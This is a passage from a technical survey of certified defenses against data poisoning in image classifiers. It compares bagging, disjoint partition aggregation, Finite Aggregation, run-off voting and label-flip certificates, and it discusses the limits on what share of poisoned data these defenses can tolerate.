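The 0.1 percent is the chance that at least one of the 10,000 certificates is too large, not the share of certificates that are wrong. This chance comes from randomness in drawing the subsamples and in any random steps of training, and it doesn't depend on the attack. If the bounds are correct, no poisoned set within the certified size can change the idealized ensemble's prediction. A second batch of 1,000 models could still vote differently from the idealized ensemble if the attack left the two leading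 classes nearly tied.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) object that the guarantee applies only to a test set of fixed size. A deployed classifier may receive new inputs indefinitely, and the total probability of error grows with each one. DPA does not have this problem because its certificate follows directly from the counted votes.

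The objection is correct if every input has the same fixed error probability, but a defender can plan for an unlimited stream, for example by allowing input number i an error probability of 0.1 percent divided by i(i + 1). These probabilities never add up to more than 0.1 percent. The certificates then shrink slowly. For the millionth input, the 800 to 200 split would still give a certificate of about 120 replacements.

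The statistical bounds also assume that test inputs are chosen without knowledge of the models' votes. Someone who can query the ensemble repeatedly could search for inputs on which the votes of the 1,000 models happen to overstate the winning label's probability. No adjustment for the number of inputs received fixes this, because the inputs that the attacker tried and rejected matter too.

Bagging has an advantage over DPA because its proof doesn't require repeatable training. The probability that a model predicts a given label already accounts for random starting values and small rounding differences. The defender only has to use the same training procedure throughout and train each model on its own subsample alone.

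### In what sense the certificate is tight

Jia and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that no larger certificate can be derived from the same information. For any r above the certified size, there is a learning algorithm that fits the estimated bounds and a poisoned set with r changes that together make the winner lose or tie. The theorem requires the two bounds to be consistent with each other and with the number of classes, and it ignores the rounding terms. The theorem's main condition is that the defender assumes nothing about the learning algorithm.

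The proof constructs this algorithm. With 214 replacements in the example, it would vote for the winner on every subsample that contains one of the instances being replaced, and for the rival on every subsample that contains one of the replacements. No ordinary learning method behaves like this, so 214 replacements may well fail to change the outcome of the vote when the models are real neural networks.

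Rose and Oprea reach the same certificate for replacement attacks by instead measuring how far apart the two sampling distributions are. They say this kind of tightness holds only for a defender who sees just the leading classes' vote shares. Additional information can help, and Wang and colleagues prove a different certificate for almost the same ensemble that also uses how models vote when their subsample contains a particular instance. If many of those models already vote for the rival class, the attacker gains less by poisoning that instance than in the worst case.

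Rose and Oprea add random noise to the pixels of the sampled images, which allows larger certificates if the attacker can change each poisoned image only slightly. On MNIST, the benefit was substantial when the attacker could change an image by a distance of 1 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), but almost disappeared at a distance of 2. In 2026, Rose and Oprea still use plain bagging as the standard of comparison for attackers who can rewrite whole images.

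### Experiments on handwritten digits

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on 100 images each and obtained a certified accuracy of 91.1 percent at 100 poisoned images. By the general condition, the ensemble therefore classified that share of test images correctly with a gap of more than 0.31 between the estimated bounds.

Subsample size involves the same trade-off as the number of parts in DPA. With larger subsamples, certified accuracy starts higher but falls faster as the attack grows. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues improved the results significantly by using a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from the images. Each base model then needed only 100 images instead of their standard 500. They assume that nobody poisoned that network's training data.

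Very small subsamples can also be unbalanced. Ten images drawn from two classes may include seven or eight of one class, and a model trained on them tends to favor it. Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving the rarer class more weight in training. They also add to every subsample any instances the defender knows to be clean. The proof still holds because the attacker cannot alter those instances, and adding them raised certified accuracy at every attack size.

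Chen and colleagues also compared sampling with replacement, sampling without replacement, and deciding separately for each instance whether to include it. On the two-digit version of MNIST, with about ten images per model, certified accuracy reached zero at 857, 855 and 868 poisoned images respectively. The three methods performed almost identically on the full MNIST set and on CIFAR-10.

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with two earlier approaches on the same two-digit task, which has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. They adjusted all the methods to have similar certified accuracy without an attack. At 50 poisoned images, bagging kept a certified accuracy of 96.95 percent, while the other two fell to zero.

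*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) takes one of these approaches, differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single instance can influence the model much. The guarantee weakens rapidly as more instances are changed. At the setting used in the comparison, one changed instance can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 1.35, apart from a small additional allowance. For 50 instances, the factor is more than three million, which makes the guarantee useless. Later researchers have improved this analysis, including two groups that Rose and Oprea cite from 2023 and 2026, so the 2020 result doesn't rule out the approach.

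The other approach, from *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), randomly flips features and labels throughout the training set, trains many models on the noisy copies and combines their predictions by vote. Its certificate counts changed values rather than changed instances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a label, so Jia and colleagues divided the certified number of values by 785. Certifying 50 rewritten images would require tolerating 39,250 changed values. The method was designed for attacks that alter a few values, so the score of zero shows only that it is unsuitable for attacks on whole instances.

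### Bagging or disjoint partitions

DPA is the closer competitor because it defends against the same kind of attack. Wang and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned images, DPA certified more than 46 percent of test images, while bagging and its variants certified less than 40 percent. With 20, DPA certified about 34 percent and the others less than 25 percent. The first DPA figure comes from an ensemble of 50 models and the second from one of 250, but the larger ensemble led at both attack sizes, with 44 and 34 percent. They conclude that DPA usually works better in practice, and they attribute part of its lead to how inefficient it is to estimate probabilities from a sample of models.

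The comparison favors DPA, however, because DPA's figure for 10 covers only 5 replacements, while bagging's covers 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bagging's guarantee is somewhat more general but regard insertion as the most practical attack. Bagging can certify more changes if all of them are insertions. With 500 images per model, a gap that certifies 10 replacements also certifies 17 insertions. The figure of less than 40 percent therefore also applies to 17 insertions, and DPA's 34 percent at 20 is no longer clearly better.

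On MNIST, counting changes as replacements puts bagging ahead of DPA instead of behind it. Wang and colleagues report that DPA with 1,200 models certified 92.1 percent of test images against 100 insertions or deletions, but 86.5 percent against 200, which corresponds to 100 replacements. Bagging certified 91.1 percent against 100 replacements. The experiments used different neural networks, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling method.

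## Larger certificates from overlapping parts, run-off votes and model analysis

The DPA certificate uses only the number of models that vote for each class. Three later methods prove larger certificates by using more information about the models. Finite Aggregation uses the votes of the particular models that a training instance can affect. Run-Off Election counts the preferences of models whose first choice is neither of the two leading classes. EnsembleCert, which covers only flipped labels, calculates how many flips it takes to change each model's vote instead of assuming that one is enough.

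### Split, spread and vote

In DPA, each training instance reaches a single model. In Finite Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, it reaches d models. The ensemble also has d times as many models, so each one still trains on the same share of the data. The method has three steps:

1. Split: a hash of each instance assigns it to one of K small buckets.
2. Spread: a fixed rule sends each bucket to d of the K models, so that every model receives d buckets.
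3. Vote: each model trains on its buckets, and the ensemble returns the most common label.

With d = 32 and K = 1,600, for example, each model trains on 32 of the 1,600 buckets, or a fiftieth of the data, as in DPA with 50 models. With d = 1, the method is the same as DPA.

The spreading rule uses d offsets, drawn once with a fixed random seed. If the offsets are 0, 5 and 11, bucket 20 goes to models 20, 25 and 31. Counting wraps around from the last model to the first. An instance's hash therefore determines which models train on it, whatever else is in the training set, as the DPA proof requires.

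Each instance reaches more models than in DPA but affects the same share of the votes, d out of K. The attacker cannot choose the d models one by one because they form a fixed group, and the defender can check how each group votes on the test input.

Suppose c is the winning class and the attacker wants a rival, b, to overtake it. If the attacker changes one instance in bucket j, at worst all d models that use this bucket will vote for b. How much this narrows the gap between c and b depends on how those models voted before.

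| Model's previous vote | Narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|
| c | 2 |
| another class | 1 |
| b | 0 |

A model that already votes for b cannot give it a second vote, so capturing that model gains the attacker nothing. Let w(j, b) be the sum of these values over the d models that use bucket j. The theorem states that no r insertions and deletions can change the prediction if, for every rival b,

(sum of the r largest values of w(j, b)) ≤ v(c) − v(b) − t(b),

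where v counts votes and t is the extra vote for a rival that wins ties, as in the DPA theorem.

The proof is that changing r instances affects at most r buckets, and together these buckets can narrow the gap by at most the sum of their separate effects. The real effect may be smaller because two poisoned buckets can feed the same model, which the sum then counts twice.

Each value of w(j, b) is at most 2d, and equals 2d only if all d models vote for c. Replacing every value with 2d gives a certificate based on the vote gap alone, as in DPA. For the same set of votes, the Finite Aggregation certificate is therefore never smaller than this one.

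Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a cat. In DPA with six models, three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned instance can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which leaves cat and dog tied at two votes each.

The Finite Aggregation version has 12 models and d = 2. The votes have the same proportions, with six for cat and two for each other class. Each bucket feeds two neighboring models, and in this example no two neighbors vote alike. A poisoned instance can therefore reach only one model that votes for cat. If both models it reaches switch to dog, cat still wins by five votes to four.

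In this example, Finite Aggregation has an advantage over DPA only if dog wins ties. It then certifies one poisoned instance and DPA certifies none. If cat wins ties, both certify one.

### What overlapping parts gain and cost

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The table shows the largest gain in certified accuracy on each dataset. All three comparisons used d = 32, and the attack size is the number of insertions and deletions.

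| Data | DPA models | Finite Aggregation models | Attack size | DPA | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 38,400 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,600 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 3,200 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, because each model trained on as much data as before. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the average base model was 56.15 percent accurate in DPA and 56.27 percent in Finite Aggregation.

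Wang and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same models, to separate the effect of the new theorem from that of retraining. On MNIST, the new certificate was larger for 58 percent of test images, by about 18 instances on average. On CIFAR-10 with 1,600 models, it was larger for 38 percent of images, but usually by only one instance.

The gains disappear for very large attacks. On MNIST, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 certified 31.09 percent of images at an attack size of 500, while DPA certified 32.42 percent. A DPA certificate of 500 requires a gap of at least 1,000 among 1,200 votes. When the models agree this closely, nearly every bucket feeds only models that vote for the winner, so analyzing the buckets separately provides little extra information.

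The main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows in proportion to d. On CIFAR-10, training 250 networks for DPA took about 3 hours on one graphics card, while training the 4,000 networks for Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours. Prediction is also slower.

If d grew without limit, the method would become a form of bagging in which each instance joins each subsample independently with a fixed probability. Finite Aggregation approximates this with a fixed set of models, so its certificates are deterministic, like DPA's.

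### A run-off between the two leading classes

Finite Aggregation changes which data the models are trained on but keeps the ordinary vote. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote instead. Unlike the DPA certificate, it uses the models that vote for neither of the two leading classes.

A neural network gives every class a score and votes for the class with the highest one. The scores also show which of any two other classes the network prefers. Run-Off Election uses them in two rounds:

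1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes advance.
2. Each model votes for whichever of these two classes it scores higher, and the class with more votes wins.

Rezaei and colleagues give an example with seven models in which one poisoned instance can change the result of an ordinary vote but not the result of a run-off. The votes in the following table are invented to match their description. Ties go to cat first, then dog, horse and deer.

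| Model | First choice | Cat or dog? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat |
| 4 | cat | cat |
| 5 | dog | dog |
| 6 | horse | cat |
| 7 | deer | cat |

In an ordinary vote, cat beats dog by three votes to two. An attacker can reverse this result with one poisoned instance that switches model 3 to dog. In a run-off, models 6 and 7 also support cat, which wins by five votes to two. Switching model 3 reduces this to four votes to three, so cat still wins unless the attacker switches a second model.

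The extra votes help only if they favor the winner. In the earlier example with 1,200 models and votes of 700, 300 and 200, the ordinary certificate was 200. Suppose 150 of the 200 models that chose the third class prefer the winner to the runner-up. The run-off result is then 850 to 350, and reversing it takes 251 changes. If all 200 prefer the runner-up, the result is 700 to 500, so 101 changes are enough and the certificate falls from 200 to 100.

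### How an attacker can win a run-off

An attacker can change the prediction by switching run-off votes from the winner to the runner-up, as in these examples, but there are two other ways. The attacker can eliminate the winner in the first round by making two other classes overtake it, or replace the runner-up with a third class that beats the winner in the run-off. Replacing the runner-up may involve taking votes away from it, which would be pointless in an ordinary vote.

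Rezaei and colleagues cover all these attacks with two calculations. The first, which they call a 1v1 certificate, gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned instances the attacker needs for one class to overtake another. The gap between the two classes is the difference in their votes, plus one if the leading class wins ties. In DPA, each poisoned instance narrows this gap by at most two, so the bound is half the gap, rounded up.

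The second calculation, the 2v1 certificate, gives the number of poisoned instances needed for classes a and b to both overtake the winner. Switching a model's vote from the winner to a narrows the gap over a by two and the gap over b by one. Switching it to b instead narrows the gap over b by two and the gap over a by one. The attacker has to divide the poisoned instances between the two classes, and the best division isn't obvious.

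Rezaei and colleagues find it by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. Let D(i, j) be the number of poisoned instances needed to close gaps of i and j. If both gaps are at least two, then

D(i, j) = 1 + min[ D(i − 1, j − 2), D(i − 2, j − 1) ].

If either gap is zero or one, D(i, j) is half the larger gap, rounded up. A computer can fill in a table of these values, starting with the smallest gaps. Closing two gaps of four takes three instances, so D(4, 4) = 3, whereas closing just one takes two.

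The certificate combines these numbers as follows:

1. For every pair of rival classes, calculate how many instances they need to overtake the winner in the first round. Keep the smallest number.
2. For every single rival, calculate how many instances it needs to overtake the runner-up in the first round and how many it needs to beat the winner in the run-off. Take the larger of these two numbers, because one poisoned instance may serve both purposes. For the runner-up itself, the first number is zero. Keep the smallest result over all rivals.
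3. The attacker needs at least the smaller of the numbers from steps 1 and 2, so the certificate is one less than this.

In the example with 1,200 models, suppose the winner has the lowest class index. Its first-round gaps over the two rivals are then 401 and 501, for a total of 902. Each poisoned instance narrows this total by at most three, so eliminating the winner takes 301 instances. Suppose also that 200 of the runner-up's 300 models prefer the winner to the third class. The winner would then beat the third class by 900 votes to 300 in a run-off, and reversing that result also takes 301 instances. The direct attack therefore needs the fewest poisoned instances, 251, so the certificate is 250.

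The run-off also works with Finite Aggregation, but the dynamic programme doesn't, because one instance can affect several models. To bound the number of instances an attacker must change to eliminate the winner, Rezaei and colleagues add the two gaps together and calculate how far each bucket can narrow the total. A captured model that used to vote for the winner narrows it by at most three, and one that voted for a class outside the contest by at most one. They also calculate the number each rival would need on its own and use the largest of the three results.

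### Gains from the run-off and from better models

Adding a run-off to existing DPA models requires no extra training. The largest gains in certified accuracy were 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB. Random variation cannot explain gains of this size, because certified accuracy typically varied by about 0.2 points in 16 repetitions on CIFAR-10 with 50 models.

Run-offs help most against large attacks. At small attack sizes they can slightly reduce certified accuracy. On GTSRB with 100 models, for example, it fell from 46.16 to 46.09 percent at attack size 5. Rezaei and colleagues explain that the run-off also counts models that are inaccurate on the image, so it makes a few more mistakes without an attack.

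The paper's abstract also reports improvements of 12 to 27 percent over the best earlier results from combining the run-off with better base models. An anonymous reviewer had suggested training d networks on each part of the data with different random seeds and averaging their scores. Each group then casts one vote. An instance can still affect only one vote, so the DPA proof applies unchanged.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Each network trained on about a fiftieth of the data. For methods that train more than one network on each instance, d = 32. "Boosted DPA" means DPA with averaged networks.

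| Method | Networks trained | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 15 | Size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA | 1,600 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 55.53% | 46.95% |
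| Boosted DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

At size 20, boosted DPA with a run-off certified 27.68 points more than Finite Aggregation, the largest improvement in the paper. Boosting alone accounts for 27.02 of those points and the run-off for the other 0.66.

The contribution of boosting should also be treated with caution. At size 20, boosted DPA certified 47 percent with 32 networks per part but only 25.97 percent with 16. In the paper's other experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, doubling the number of networks per part changed certified accuracy by less than one point. Averaging more networks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, and the result needs confirmation from an independent experiment.

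With 50 networks, DPA with a run-off was slightly behind Finite Aggregation at sizes 5 and 10, level with it at size 15 and ahead at size 20. Finite Aggregation needed 32 times as much training, so a defender with limited computing power would do better to add the run-off first.

### Counting the flips that change a model

Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election still assume that one poisoned instance completely controls every model trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, from April 2026, drops this assumption for attackers who can only flip labels. Its method for ensembles, EnsembleCert, builds on SS-DPA, the variant of DPA for flipped labels.

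EnsembleCert starts from a table that lists, for every model and class, the smallest number of flipped labels in the model's part that would make the model vote for that class. It then looks for the smallest total number of flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

Suppose five models choose between two classes and vote four to one. The SS-DPA formula certifies one flip, because two changed votes would reverse the result. If changing the four majority models' votes takes 2, 5, 9 and 12 flips respectively, an attack needs at least seven flips to change two of them, so the certificate is six.

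With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Switching a model's vote from the winner to the chosen rival narrows the gap between them by two. Switching it from the winner to a third class narrows the gap by only one but may take far fewer flips. Switching a vote from a third class to the rival also narrows the gap by one.

Choosing among these options is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one selects items with the greatest total value within a weight limit. Here the attacker selects at most one change per model and looks for the selection that closes the gap with the fewest flips. Standard algorithms solve this in time that grows with the square of the number of models, while checking every combination of votes would take exponential time.

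The knapsack calculation requires the rival to overtake only the original winner, although it would have to beat every other class to become the new prediction. This simplification doesn't change the certificate. If the smallest attack in favor of one rival puts a different class first, the same flips are also an attack in favor of that class, so the minimum over all rivals is the same with or without the stricter requirement.

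### Why very wide networks are easier to analyze

Calculating how many label flips would change a neural network's vote is harder than combining those numbers. Flipping a label changes training, so the calculation must account for the model that every possible set of flips would produce. LabelCert, an earlier exact method, is practical only for a few hundred training instances. The 2026 paper's other method, ScaLabelCert, scales to MNIST and CIFAR-10 because it is limited to extremely wide networks.

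As the layers of a network become wider, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel method, a simpler classifier based on a measure of similarity between inputs. This measure is called the network's neural tangent kernel. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the classifier multiplies each training label by a weight and by the training instance's similarity to the test input. The sign of the sum of these products is the predicted class.

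The weights normally depend on the labels, which makes the problem difficult. However, the paper proves that if the cap on the weights is set low enough, every weight equals the cap, whatever the labels are. Each label then makes a fixed contribution for or against the prediction, and flipping the label reverses that contribution.

Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 10. Flipping the first changes its contribution from 4 to −4 and reduces the total to 2. Also flipping the second reduces the total to −4, which changes the prediction. The attacker does best by flipping the largest contributions first, so at least two flips are needed and the exact certificate is one flip.

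The calculation is also exact for a single model with many classes. For an ensemble with many classes, the calculation requires the number of flips that would make each model vote for each class, which is too hard to compute exactly. The researchers instead calculate upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in the experiments.

### Few parts or many

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the largest improvement, an ensemble of only 10 models had a median certificate of 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. The paper reports the difference as up to 26.5 percent. Without an analysis of the models, 10 votes can certify at most five flips, so nearly all of the 219 comes from that analysis.

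These medians include only correctly classified images. Levine and Feizi's median certified robustness covers the whole test set, which makes it lower for the same certificates, so the two are not directly comparable.

Dividing the data into more parts makes the old assumption more realistic, because a single flipped label can often change the vote of a model trained on only a few labels. In all the experiments, the new certificate came closer to the ordinary one as the number of parts grew, and eventually equalled it.

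The advantage of using few parts also depends on strong regularization, meaning that the training method strictly limits the influence of individual examples. The medians of 219 and 173 come from strongly regularized models. With weak regularization, more parts gave larger certificates, as in earlier work.

On MNIST, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 models to 82 with 1,200 models. Levine and Feizi had already certified a median of 645 flips on MNIST in 2020, using 3,000 ordinary networks and the stricter definition of the median. The new analysis improves the certificate for a given set of models, but the models used here were not the most robust ones available.

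The researchers also tested single models trained on all the labels. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 label flips, or 2 percent of the training set, while an ordinary SS-DPA ensemble of 1,000 models cannot certify more than 500 flips. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, one type of single model kept a certified accuracy of almost 80 percent at an attack size where the best ensemble of the same type had none.

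These results call into question whether dividing the data makes the models more robust. Dividing the data provides a certificate for any learning algorithm, even one that nobody knows how to analyze. But if the model can be analyzed directly, dividing the data may only make each model easier to change.

So far, this alternative applies only under narrow conditions. Like SS-DPA, it assumes that the attacker cannot alter or insert images. The main experiments are also on infinitely wide networks. Real networks get closer to this ideal as their layers widen, but the certificate is an approximation for any finite width.

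The networks were simple. On CIFAR-10, each had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it computed a linear function of features that another network had extracted. The researchers also combined EnsembleCert with existing certificates for networks of ordinary width and for linear classifiers trained on randomly altered labels. They again obtained larger certificates than SS-DPA when the number of parts was small or moderate.

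### The best certificates against general poisoning in 2026

EnsembleCert's results do not apply to attackers who can insert or delete whole instances. For this more general threat, *Exact Certification* still described DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election as the state of the art in April 2026. That paper builds on partition methods, and its assessment does not come from a new comparison.

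The run-off variants of 2023 usually have the highest published certified accuracy, but no single variant is best in every setting. On CIFAR-10, with each network trained on 1/250 of the data, Finite Aggregation with a run-off led at attack sizes from 10 to 50, and boosted DPA with a run-off led at 60. On MNIST, plain Finite Aggregation led narrowly at sizes 100 and 200, and boosted DPA with a run-off led from 300 upward.

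Rezaei and colleagues did not include bagging in their tables. Because bagging counts a replacement as one change rather than two, the published results don't establish which method is best against an attacker who replaces instances.

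## Why the tolerated share of poisoned data is one percent or less

Dividing a certificate by n, the size of the training set, gives the poisoning rate that the certificate covers. For a voting defense that treats its base models as black boxes, this rate has an upper limit that depends on m, the number of instances per base model. Reducing m raises the limit but makes the base models less accurate. On harder tasks, their accuracy falls sharply while the rate is still far below one percent.

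### The ceiling for disjoint partitions

In DPA, an attacker who controls just over half of the base models can overturn even a unanimous vote. Each inserted or deleted instance gives the attacker at most one model, so no certificate can exceed K/2. The K models share n instances, which makes K equal to n/m, and the tolerated rate is at most

K/(2n) = 1/(2m).

A certificate for one percent of the data therefore requires base models that train on an average of 50 instances or fewer. For five percent, the limit is 10. These limits do not depend on the size of the training set. With more data, a defender can train more models and tolerate more poisoned instances, but the tolerated share stays the same unless each model can learn enough from fewer instances.

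Votes are rarely unanimous. If the winner leads its closest rival by a share g of the votes, the certificate covers a poisoning rate of up to about g/(2m). Halving m doubles this rate only if the lead stays the same, but the lead usually shrinks because each model has learned less.

Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election have the same ceiling. In Finite Aggregation, each instance reaches d models, but the ensemble is also d times as large, so n/(2m) instances still reach half of the models. Run-Off Election ends in a vote among the same K models. EnsembleCert calculates how many flipped labels each model withstands, so it can exceed the ceiling, but only for attacks that flip labels.

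*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit on how many poisoned instances bagging can tolerate, however the base models' training data is chosen. An attacker wins by poisoning the smallest group of instances that together appear in the training data of more than half of the models. This group is generally too hard to compute exactly, but in a partition it contains one instance from each of just over half of the K parts.

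### The ceiling for bagging

Bagging's ceiling follows from the condition that Jia and colleagues proved for replacements. If every possible base model votes for the winner, the gap g is 1, and the condition becomes

r < n · (1 − (1/2)^(1/m)) ≈ 0.69 · n/m.

When subsamples contain an average of 0.69 poisoned instances (the natural logarithm of 2), half of all possible subsamples contain at least one. In a partition, an attacker can reach half the parts with an average of 0.5 per part. Random sampling requires a higher average because some subsamples receive two or more poisoned instances.

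The ceiling for insertions is almost the same, but deletions have no ceiling, because every subsample that the defender could draw after a deletion was already possible before it. If all the subsamples produced votes for the winner before the deletion, they still do afterward. In DPA, by contrast, a part that loses an instance becomes a training set that the defender has never used, so the proof must allow its model to vote for any class.

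The figures 1/(2m) and 0.69/m are also in different units. DPA's ceiling is measured in insertions and deletions, and bagging's in replacements. A replacement can affect two parts of a partition, so DPA's ceiling for replacements is only 1/(4m). Bagging's ceiling isn't halved in this way, because the new instance takes the old one's place in the sampling.

| Instances per model (m) | DPA, insertions or deletions | DPA, replacements | Bagging, replacements |
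|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.069% |

In practice, bagging cannot quite reach its theoretical maximum because the defender must estimate the probabilities from a finite number of votes. With n = 60,000 and m = 100, the formula allows 414 replacements. If 1,000 models all agree, the statistical bounds for a test set of 10,000 images reduce this to about 390.

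### What ensembles certified in practice

The following table shows the results that Levine and Feizi published for DPA in 2020. The certificates count insertions and deletions.

| Data | K | m | Base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling (K/2) | Median as share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 | 0.85% |
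| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 | 0.010% |

On MNIST, reducing m from 50 to 20 images per model raised the ceiling from 1 to 2.5 percent of the training set, but the median certificate rose only from 0.75 to 0.85 percent. The median was 448 images with 1,200 models, which requires a lead of about 75 percent of the votes, and 509 images with 3,000 models, which requires only 34 percent, so the additional models barely compensated for the smaller lead.

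On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models made the ceiling five times as high, but the median lead fell from about 36 to 4 percent of the votes, so the median certificate fell from 9 to 5. A one percent ceiling requires training each model on 50 images, and at that size the ensemble misclassified more than half of the test images.

The rates also depend on how many classes share the data. The 20 changes certified on GTSRB are 0.05 percent of the training set but about 2 percent of an average class, since the 43 classes have about 900 images each. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, 9 changes are less than 0.2 percent of a class.

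SS-DPA, which covers only flipped labels, gave much higher rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

| Data | K | Base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling (K/2) | Median as share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 600 | 0.81% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1,500 | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 | 0.05% |
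| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 | 0.78% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 25 | 0.06% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 | 50 | 0.13% |
| GTSRB | 200 | 91.5% | 96.3% | 99 | 100 | 0.25% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 200 | 0.45% |

With few models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the median certificate was at or within one flip of the maximum possible for that number of models. The models agreed so closely that only their number limited the certificate, and training more of them raised it with little loss of accuracy.

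### How far the one percent figure holds

Hammoudeh and Lowd say that instance-wise certificates generally cover only small poisoning rates, such as one percent or less. For general poisoning, the 2020 results come close to one percent only on MNIST, which is an easy task. The best median rate on CIFAR-10 was almost fifty times lower than on MNIST.

Later methods have narrowed this difference only slightly. The 2023 version of DPA with averaged networks and a run-off certified 56 percent of CIFAR-10 images against 15 changes to the training set, but less than 48 percent against 20. The median image was therefore certified against fewer than 20 changes, or less than 0.04 percent of the training set.

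The tolerated share can, however, exceed one percent. In the 2020 bagging experiments on the digits 1 and 7, with about ten images per model, certified accuracy reached zero only at around 860 poisoned images out of 13,007, or 6.6 percent of the data. This is close to the ceiling of 871 images that the formula gives for m = 10. The median tolerated share was lower, because 6.6 percent is where the last certificates disappeared. Against flipped labels alone, SS-DPA certified predictions on the same task with up to 45.8 percent of the labels flipped.

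### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that every defense faces a trade-off like this one. Let L be the smallest number of clean instances from which a suitable learning method can predict a given test input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that no defense can tolerate more than n/L poisoned instances, up to a constant factor.

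More precisely, for any learning method and any n, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data should be able to reduce the probability of the correct answer to that of a random guess, using on average at most a constant times n/L insertions and deletions. L is defined separately for each test input because some inputs are harder than others. For example, models usually learn to recognize the digit 1 more easily than 8 or 9.

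Intuitively, a learner needs a sample of L instances to learn the task. If n/L of the n instances are bad, a random sample of L instances contains about one bad instance on average.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three artificial families of tasks. In the easiest, the data contains k different inputs, each with its own label, as if a perfect feature extractor had already sorted the images into k groups. A learner needs on the order of k instances to work out which label belongs to which group. An attacker can swap two labels throughout the data, which changes about 2/k of the instances. A learner that treats all labels alike must then swap its answers for those two groups.

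The second family is the hardest kind of classification because the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorize them. With 1,000 equally common inputs, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 training instances to have a good chance of seeing the input it will be tested on. The attacker needs to alter only the copies of that input, which make up about a thousandth of the data.

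In the third family, each class is a round cloud of points that follows a normal distribution, and the learner has to find the center nearest to the test input. The closer the input lies to the midpoint between two centers, the more data the learner needs and the less poison the attacker needs. Wang and colleagues show that these two amounts are inversely proportional here as well.

They also prove two more general results about distinguishing two data distributions. Let δ be the distance between the distributions, measured as the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Distinguishing them with fixed confidence takes at least a constant times 1/δ instances. An attacker can make n instances from one distribution look exactly like data from the other by changing δn of them on average.

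These theorems support the conjecture but don't prove it for every task. Learning a task may require distinguishing many distributions at once, which could take far more data than distinguishing the closest two. The attack in the second theorem would then be larger than the conjecture predicts.

If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most efficient learning method can come within a constant factor of the best possible defense. The defender can then give each model about L instances, so that K is about n/L. If the models agree by a fixed margin, the certificate is also proportional to n/L. Another defense could still tolerate several times as much poison. The certificates for flipped labels don't contradict the conjecture, because it concerns an attacker who can insert and delete whole instances.

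### Learning from fewer instances

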